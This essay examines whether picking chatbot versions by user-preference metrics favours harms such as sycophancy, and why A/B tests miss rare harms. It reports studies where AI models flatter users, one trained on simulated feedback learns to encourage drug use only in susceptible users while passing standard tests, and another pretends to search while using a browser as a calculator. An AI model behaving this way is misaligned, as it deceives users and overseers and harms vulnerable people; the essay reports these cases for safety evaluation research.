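In the live chat, the sycophantic model raised participants' stated likelihood of using it again by 13% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

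The live chat resembles a small A/B test between two candidates that differ in one trait. The more harmful candidate scored better on both quality and return. This is good evidence that sycophancy itself can raise a preference metric, which the thumbs-up data from Claude could not establish.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage a company would see. The less sycophantic model disapproved of the user's actions, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, where a person's view could still change. Two finalists from one company would differ much less than these two models, and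 most of their conversations would not be about personal disputes. The experiment also did not check whether participants who said they would return actually did.

In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person wrote the reply and others that an AI did. Those told it was from an AI rated it lower, but it changed their judgement just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a reply had little effect.

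### How much agreement people like

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested five levels of validation, from critical to a "hyper-sycophantic" style that glorifies the user's point of view. An experiment with only two levels can't show whether people want as much flattery as possible. About 1,000 participants read accounts of work or personal conflicts and rated the replies. As validation increased, their trust in the AI and their view of its competence rose and then fell. That pattern would favour candidate models that flatter only moderately.

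People also react differently to different parts of sycophancy. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 participants to read conversations between a chatbot and another person. Their answers separated into three components: excitement, which they viewed favourably; obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, which they viewed unfavourably; and uncritical agreement, on which their views were mixed. Selection by user preference might therefore remove the most obvious flattery but do little about a model that quietly agrees with bad ideas, which could well be the more dangerous fault.

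In both studies, participants judged replies written for someone else. People may find it harder to recognise flattery when it is aimed at them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest.

Some users notice sycophancy and dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Users complained that praise wasted their time or led them to make bad decisions. They tested the chatbot by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be someone else, or asking a competing chatbot the same question. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and said it helped them.

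Noshin and colleagues found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so we can infer little from the sample about how many users notice it. The discussions also suggest that users' impressions can be unreliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said that versions after May had become too agreeable. This is roughly the reverse of the usual account, in which OpenAI withdrew an April version for sycophancy, although the user may have had a different version in mind.

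The public reaction to GPT-4o was divided too. Many users complained about the April update, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Neither reaction contradicts the good results in OpenAI's user tests, because a return rate is an average. If 90% of users come back 0.5 percentage points more often and the other 10% come back 2 points less often, the rate still rises by 0.25 points, and the new version wins even though one user in ten likes it less.

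### Which responses people choose

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used three large datasets of response pairs to check whether people chose the more agreeable response. An automated grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophancy.

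Most of the measured preferences were weak. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, the chosen response was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. So when one response was more agreeable, voters picked it 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which paid workers chose the more helpful response. It was only 52% for Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries to study how their values differ.

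Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter, especially since much of the preference appeared when the user was right. But the results differ between datasets in the cases that matter most, where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, it was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. Some groups in the analysis had little more than 100 comparisons, so single figures may be imprecise.

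The Chatbot Arena result is probably the most relevant to a company that chooses models by user preference. Chatbot Arena voters ask their own questions and judge the answers by their own standards, like users in an A/B test, whereas paid raters follow instructions. The same model could therefore do well with users and badly with trained raters. However, the two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, which may differ in quality as well as agreeableness, so the votes don't measure a preference for agreement alone.

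### Training on users' reactions

Meta has also published a test of several versions of one model on real users. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a response, but do so for only about one response in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions and then trained three candidates that differed only in how much weight this reward received. Each candidate answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

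| Weight on predicted love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Separate reward models, not users, scored the candidates for helpfulness and safety. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both candidates trained on love reactions. These candidates were also more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation. The third candidate sometimes kept saying goodbye when the conversation wasn't over.

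A company choosing among these three by love reactions would have picked the one with the lowest helpfulness score and the most obvious fault. Among published results, this comes closest to the comparison needed to test whether choosing by user preference selects for harm. But Meta created the differences by training on the preference metric itself, so it is unsurprising that the best-liked candidate lost the most helpfulness. Candidates that differ for other reasons might show another pattern. Han and colleagues also didn't measure sycophancy or follow what happened to users. The smaller gain in love reactions is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

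The same paper also reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in love reactions across ten earlier versions of the model, none of them trained directly on love reactions. The reward model that made the predictions responds mainly to positive tone. It is poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes lowers the scores of appropriate refusals. So love reactions at Meta seem to have varied between versions largely in line with tone. This suggests that choosing versions by love reactions would do little to protect users from a cheerful model that gets things wrong, though it doesn't show that the better-liked versions were more harmful.

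In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if to a therapist. The researchers made 2% of them gullible or dependent, and these users approved when the model encouraged destructive behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

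Williams and colleagues examined the checkpoint with the highest reward, reasoning that a developer would choose it in practice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding safety data to the training improved such scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, not that 2% of real users would behave this way. The approval that Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggests that some such users do exist.

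Selection would be much less likely to produce this behaviour, because a candidate that already manipulated a few people would gain very little in an average over all users.

### The dispute over where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. If people like agreement, a model trained to please them should learn to agree. Two studies from late 2026 tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training in models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints.

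Yang and colleagues applied three tests of sycophancy to three such families of models, giving nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that developers' choice of training data is probably more to blame than users' preferences.

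This is strong evidence about these models but weaker evidence about ChatGPT. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three families was trained on thumbs-up ratings from a commercial chatbot's users. Sycophancy also sometimes rose later in training. Olmo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 79.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training, and 93.5% in its final version. Most of that increase came after a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

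The other study, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explains part of the disagreement. Researchers usually count how often a model changes a correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. That number depends both on how much the suggestion influences the model and on how confident the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore separate the two:

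lead = log(probability of the model's answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, so its lead is 1.10. A user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 45% and 40%. The push is 0.98, less than the lead, so the model keeps its answer. A model that started at 50% and 30% would have a lead of only 0.51, so the same push would make it switch. The second model looks more sycophantic even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

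Tests of 13 checkpoints from five model families found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model (one that has only been pre-trained) shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user objected in conversation. All the models with further training gave in to these objections more often than their base models. So people who trace sycophancy to pre-training and people who trace it to later stages may both be right about different behaviours.

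Bhattacharjee and colleagues identify two further sources of sycophancy. The first is the instructions given to the language models that developers increasingly use to grade responses during training. Instructions to reward qualities such as empathy can lead these graders to reward agreement. In an experiment on one small model, instructions that emphasised such values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with instructions that suppressed them, though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. The second source, personal information, had a larger effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A company that tests candidate models without user profiles may therefore underestimate how sycophantic the models will be in use.

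These studies don't establish whether selection makes sycophancy worse, because they mainly explain its average level, while selection depends on differences between candidates. Sycophancy in Olmo 3 changed by more than ten points after pre-training, so final candidates whose later training differs could also differ in sycophancy, though probably by less.

### From conversations to candidates

Nearly all of this evidence compares conversations or responses, but the shift in harm from selection depends on the correlation across candidates. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that users give thumbs-up to a share a of a candidate's ordinary conversations, that a share D of its conversations are harmful, and that the thumbs-up rate is higher by δ in harmful ones. The candidate's overall thumbs-up rate is then

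T = a + δ × D

A study of conversations estimates δ. Even if δ is positive and the same for every candidate, the correlation across candidates is

ρ = (δ × σ_D + c × σ_a) ÷ σ_T

where σ_D, σ_a and σ_T are the standard deviations of D, a and T across candidates, and c is the correlation between a and D. This last number is the important unknown. It is negative if better-made candidates are both more pleasant to use and less harmful, and positive if the changes that make a model more pleasant in ordinary conversations also make it more harmful in others.

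Suppose, for example, that users give harmful conversations a thumbs-up 5 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, and that the thumbs-up rate in ordinary conversations has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across candidates. The share of conversations that are harmful might also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across candidates if the harm is rare, or 5 points if it is common, like mild sycophancy.

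| Correlation between ordinary approval and harm (c) | ρ for a rare harm | ρ for a common harm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| +0.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

When a harm is rare, users' approval of the harmful conversations themselves has almost no effect on how much selection increases the harm. If c is zero, using a perfect metric to choose the best liked of ten candidates increases the harm by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that selection favours severe disempowerment, even if the behaviour causes those ratings. They matter more for training, which can reward each such conversation directly.

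The same preference can have a substantial effect when the harm is common, so the case for worrying about sycophancy is stronger. Models endorse users in a large share of conversations about personal problems, and Cheng and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment that this can raise ratings. But if c is −0.5, the effect disappears even for a common harm, and the published evidence doesn't rule out that value.

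Researchers could test whether users prefer harmful behaviour by measuring both preference and harm in many models, and they already have some of the data. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the user's apparent opinion. Among current flagship models, the score ranges from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Yu and Rau also compared the sycophancy of ten models. Neither study compares its results with users' preferences. Researchers could combine the results with Chatbot Arena scores, but a correlation across companies might not hold among one company's final candidates.

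A company could make the right comparison with its own records, but it would need a fair number of candidates. If return rate and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.5 across ten candidates, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. With fifty candidates, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Neither interval allows for noise in the two measurements.

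## Harms too rare for the test to detect

A company can record a harm in its A/B test and still fail to notice that a candidate model makes it more common. Every user provides data on whether people return the next day, so a moderately large test measures the return rate precisely. Serious harms affect far fewer people. If one user in a thousand has a crisis, a test with 10,000 users in each arm will include about ten such users per arm, and an arm could have fifteen by chance alone.

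### How many users a test needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Many of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, so this isn't a count of people harmed. But it is a realistic starting point for asking whether a test could show that a new version makes such episodes more common.

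A significance test can give a false alarm when two versions are equally safe, or it can miss a real difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They also want high power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and usually aim for 80%. If the harm affects a share p of users under the old version and q under the new one, the test needs

users per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

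where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate (counting differences in both directions) and 0.84 to the 80% power.

| Increase over 0.07% | Users needed per arm | Expected cases, old and new | Extra people among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 34,000 | 24 and 47 | 560,000 |
| 50% | 112,000 | 78 and 118 | 280,000 |
| 10% | 2.4 million | 1,650 and 1,810 | 56,000 |

To detect a doubling of any rare harm, a test needs about 24 expected cases in the old version's arm. If the harm affects one user in a million, each arm needs about 24 million users.

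The same test can be very sensitive to what users like. With 60,000 users per arm, a company has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the next-day return rate from 40% to 40.8%. It has a 96% chance of detecting a doubling of the psychosis rate, but only a 54% chance of detecting a 50% rise and about a 7% chance of detecting a 10% rise. So the company could easily learn that a candidate brings users back slightly more often but miss that it would add 56,000 people to those in crisis each week.

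A very large company can run a big enough test to avoid this problem. An arm of 2.4 million users would have been 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. A company with one million users couldn't detect the 10% rise even if it put all of them in the test.

### When cases are hard to recognise

These figures assume that the company identifies every case correctly. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its estimates considerably. It also explains that a detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Even clinicians who rated how well the chatbot responded in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

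Suppose an automated detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand. At a true rate of 0.07%, nearly two-thirds of the users it flags are healthy. If the true rate doubles, the share of users flagged rises only from 0.16% to 0.21%, and the test needs about 92,000 users per arm to detect the change, instead of the 34,000 it would need with an error-free detector.

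### What it means to find no cases

Sometimes a test finds no cases of a harm. If the harm affects a share p of users, the probability of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate. Doctors call this the rule of three. If a company sees no cases among 10,000 users, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 240,000 people among 800 million.

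The rule gives only an upper limit, so even a perfectly safe model gets the same 0.03%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that this can make harms that nobody has observed seem more common than they are. The review adds that the rule works for subgroups. The clinicians Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed said that people prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. At 5%, a test of 10,000 users would include 500 of them, and finding no cases among them would leave open a rate as high as 0.6%.

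The rule also assumes that the company looks for the harm and recognises it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long, before accepting a claim that a treatment had none. If a detector finds only half of all cases, the upper limit doubles, and if it finds none, the test cannot set a limit at all. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, when OpenAI released the harmful versions of GPT-4o in spring 2025, it was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Even a much larger A/B test would therefore not have helped OpenAI detect those harms.

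### How an average can hide a concentrated harm

Suppose a company could measure every user's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100. Under a new version, 99.9% of users gain half a point and the other 0.1% lose 50 points. The average rises by 0.45 points. With 60,000 users per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.09, so the company would see a clear improvement. It would then release the version to 800 million people, and 800,000 of them would lose 50 points.

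The harm lowers the average gain only from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference too small for the test to detect. Counting users with very low scores would make the harm easier to detect. If 0.5% of users scored below 20 under the old version, and all the badly affected users also fall below 20, the share rises to 0.6%. The same test would detect that increase about 65% of the time.

A preference metric may record the harm as a benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day during their crises. If the 0.1% of users who suffer most go from returning on 40% of days to returning every day, the average return rate rises by 0.06 percentage points. A model that manipulates only its most susceptible users, as one did in the experiment with simulated users, could therefore pass a test based on averages.

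A company can't count how many users a new version has made worse off, because each user in the test gets only one version. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows how to calculate the smallest and largest shares of users who could have been harmed, given the data. For example, suppose 60% of users do well under the old version and 60% do well under the new one. If they are the same people, nobody was harmed. But the 40% who do badly under the new version might all have done well under the old one, in which case 40% of users were harmed.

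Information about users narrows this range. Suppose that half the users are in group A, where the share doing well rises from 80% to 90%, and half are in group B, where it falls from 40% to 30%. The overall share stays at 60%, but at least 10% of group B must be worse off. Combining the ranges for the two groups shows that between 5% and 25% of all users are worse off. That range is still wide, but it shows that the new version harmed some users even though it had no average effect.

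LinkedIn has used a measure of inequality to detect changes that benefit some users more than others. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) introduces it with a website whose ten users each visit once a day. If a new feature raises the average to two visits, perhaps all ten now visit twice, or perhaps one person visits eleven times and the others still visit once. The Atkinson index compares the average with another kind of average that gives more weight to low values. Using the geometric mean, it is

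1 − geometric mean ÷ ordinary mean

which is 0 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. For a chatbot, a high index would be a reason to look at the heaviest users, although it doesn't show whether heavy use is doing them any harm.

### The cost of checking many harms

A company that tracks only one harm may miss others, but tracking many produces false alarms. If a company tests 20 unrelated safety metrics at the 5% level, and the candidate is exactly as safe as the old version on all of them, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant difference. Half of such differences will make the candidate look safer, so the chance of a false alarm about harm is about 40%.

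The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.02. The test then needs 1.9 times as many users, so detecting a doubling takes 64,000 per arm instead of 34,000. If the company applies the correction without adding users, its chance of detecting the doubling falls from 80% to 41%.

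A less demanding option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most 5% × i ÷ 20, and flags every metric up to that rank. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are large, this method flags all three metrics, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

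Both corrections make the company less likely to reject a safe model and more likely to release a harmful one. That trade may be reasonable for a cosmetic feature, but it is harder to defend when the metric is suicidal planning. However, a company that applies neither correction will investigate many false alarms, and its staff may start to dismiss the real ones.

### Putting the burden of proof on the new version

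Product teams often treat "no significant change" as evidence that a new version has not harmed a metric. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) points out that this rule is most permissive when data are scarce, because a small test rarely finds a significant change in anything. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The company sets a margin in advance, which is how much worse the metric may get, and releases the version only if the data show that any worsening is smaller than the margin.

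Suppose the margin is a 10% rise in the psychosis rate, from 0.07% to 0.077%. The test then needs about 1.77 million users per arm to have an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is equally safe and a 5% chance of passing one that is exactly 10% worse.

| Rule | Users per arm | Chance that an equally safe candidate passes | Chance that a candidate 10% worse passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless significantly worse | 60,000 | 97.5% | 93% |
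| Release only if shown non-inferior | 60,000 | 12% | 5% |
| Release unless significantly worse | 1.77 million | 97.5% | 32% |
| Release only if shown non-inferior | 1.77 million | 80% | 5% |

In a small test, the usual rule passes almost everything, while the non-inferiority test rejects almost everything, which teams don't like. According to *Neutral Is Not Free*, they often give up on non-inferiority tests because the samples they need are so hard to obtain, then go back to the usual, flawed rule.

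*Neutral Is Not Free* also objects that the usual rule is too strict when data are abundant. With 100 million users per arm, the rule would usually reject a candidate that raised the rate of a harm by only 1.5%, from 0.07% to about 0.071%. That could be excessive for a metric such as loading time. But if a harm affects 560,000 people, a 1.5% increase means 8,400 more, and rejecting a model for that might well be right.

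### Spotify's rule for guardrails

The music service Spotify uses non-inferiority tests in its rule for releasing changes. The rule distinguishes success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not worsen by more than a margin (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). Spotify recommends releasing a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test. It also checks all the metrics for significant deterioration and separately tests whether the experiment worked properly.

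Spotify corrects for multiple comparisons among its success metrics, because each additional metric gives a useless change another chance to pass. Guardrails use non-inferiority tests, where a false positive means declaring a metric safe when it has worsened by the margin or more. A change has to pass every guardrail, so adding more can't make it easier for a harmful change to pass, and each test can keep its 5% level.

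However, adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails (80% power), it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore limit the total chance of wrongly blocking a good change and divide it among the tests. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs 98.2% power, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% power. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change passed Spotify's full rule 26% of the time without corrections and 86% with them.

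*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) agrees that guardrails need no Bonferroni correction, and even calls a guardrail's false positives irrelevant to the error that matters. They are irrelevant if that error is releasing a change with no benefit, since such a change must first pass the success metrics. But a candidate that users really prefer will pass those metrics easily, and if it also causes harm, a false positive on the guardrail allows its release.

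The argument against correcting the significance levels of guardrail tests also holds only for a single new version. Suppose ten candidates each worsen one harm by exactly the margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A company choosing among many candidates should therefore use a stricter significance level for each, or retest the winner against the guardrails on new users.

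With ten million users per arm, a test could show both that a candidate has raised the psychosis rate by 5% and that the rise is within a 10% margin. A non-inferiority test alone would allow that release, but Spotify's deterioration check would block it. A margin that looks small for one release can also permit a large harm over many releases.

Spotify's rule seems better suited to hidden harms than the usual approach, because it limits the chance of missing a harm of a stated size. But it covers only the metrics the company includes, and Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to add guardrails that need too many users. Guardrails for the rarest harms need the most users, so they are the most likely to be left out.

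### Testing the model on chosen conversations

A company can collect difficult conversations and give them to every candidate instead of waiting for rare ones to occur in an A/B test. OpenAI does this because the conversations it worries about are rare. On more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, its automated graders scored 92% of responses from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as meeting its standards, compared with 27% from the August version.

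Comparing candidates on deliberately difficult conversations requires far less data than measuring harm to users directly. If one candidate responds badly in 10% of these conversations and another in 11%, about 15,000 conversations per candidate would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a 10% rise in the psychosis rate itself would take 2.4 million users per arm. The two measures are not equivalent, because a bad response doesn't always harm anyone. The company also needs to know which harm to look for, and the failure rate in difficult conversations doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

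A model's failure rate on a particular prompt can also be hard to estimate, because the model may respond differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave only their most likely response. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%. A company that sampled one response per request could easily have treated the two models as equally safe.

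To avoid collecting so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model]

Suppose the real model gives a harmful response one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it one time in ten. Each harmful response from the unsafe version then counts as 0.001 of a response. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, so their weighted total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. Sampling the real model 500 times would produce no harmful response about 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy, though the researchers tested this on only 20 leading questions and two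 models.

Estimating rare harms by creating an unsafe version of the model requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples from the original model instead. It repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to become harmful.

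Both methods still depend on which prompts are chosen. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will respond when users ask the same thing differently.

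### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Companies would also like to predict failures on prompts they haven't tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the worst prompts in a small test. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, and convert it to a score:

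score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, suggests that the highest score should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst prompt's failure probability. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. Then −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. At that rate, the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time, and the worst of a billion about 29%. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no failures.

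Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could determine whether a release is acceptable. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. My example of a billion prompts goes far beyond what they tested.

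Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can be far off even when it extrapolates only a short way. They gave eleven models real user prompts that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that each response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for every model. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

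The paper divides the forecast's error into three main parts. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true scores curve away from the straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test contains none of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low, because the line describes only ordinary prompts.

Conversations with people in crisis could easily be too rare to appear in the test. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain none about 90% of the time. No method of extrapolation can reveal how the model treats these users if its behaviour towards everyone else gives no clue.

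Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, and the models also became safer. They acknowledge that training on a safety measure can make that measure less informative, and recommend checking the model with tests not used in training.

A company's choice of forecasting method also depends on which errors it most wants to avoid. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring estimates of rare risks with a method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The method also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero, an estimate that some other scoring methods can't handle.

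### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove the last response, and have the candidate model write a new one. An automated grader then checks the new response for unwanted behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the researchers can use the results to estimate how often each behaviour will occur after release.

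The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, made similar forecasts in hindsight for earlier releases, and compared them with what happened. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts cover only some of these behaviours, all of them kinds of disallowed content. In the 13 large changes that could be compared, the replay got the direction right 12 times and the existing tests 7 times. But the replay's estimates of the rates themselves for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. For one behaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the true figure was 35.2. The researchers think most of the largest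 errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

Replaying conversations is probably the best of these methods for finding moderately rare faults before users encounter them. It can also reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, because the researchers search the new responses for unfamiliar problems. They set the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour in advance, at about 0.003%, which matches the rule of three for 100,000 conversations. A replay of one million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million about 90% of the time, yet a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a week would produce that failure about 100 times a week.

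## Harms that come later, go unnoticed or fall on others

Larger samples and better detectors help detect rare harms, but a week-long A/B test would miss some harms even if everyone on earth took part. These harms fall into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | Why a short test misses it | Chatbot example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the metric | The company reads it as success | A lonely user returns every day out of dependence, which looks like loyalty | Whether people do better or worse after losing access at random |
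| It comes later | The test ends first | A student who has the chatbot write every essay slowly gets worse at writing | Tests of users' own skills, months later and without the chatbot |
| The user can't perceive it | Ratings depend on what the user believes | A user becomes wrongly convinced that colleagues are plotting against them | Independent checks of what users believe |
| It falls on other people | The test records only users | The chatbot declares a blameless partner a narcissist | Reports from those other people, or tests that randomise whole communities |
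| It removes the user from the data | Missing people produce no measurements | A user in crisis goes to hospital and stops logging in | Follow-up of everyone who started the test, including those who left |

A single case can involve several of these kinds of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Someone in that position may use the chatbot more than ever and see nothing wrong with it.

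### When a harm looks like success

A metric can improve when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were poor. Bing's two main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great improvement by the company's own measures.

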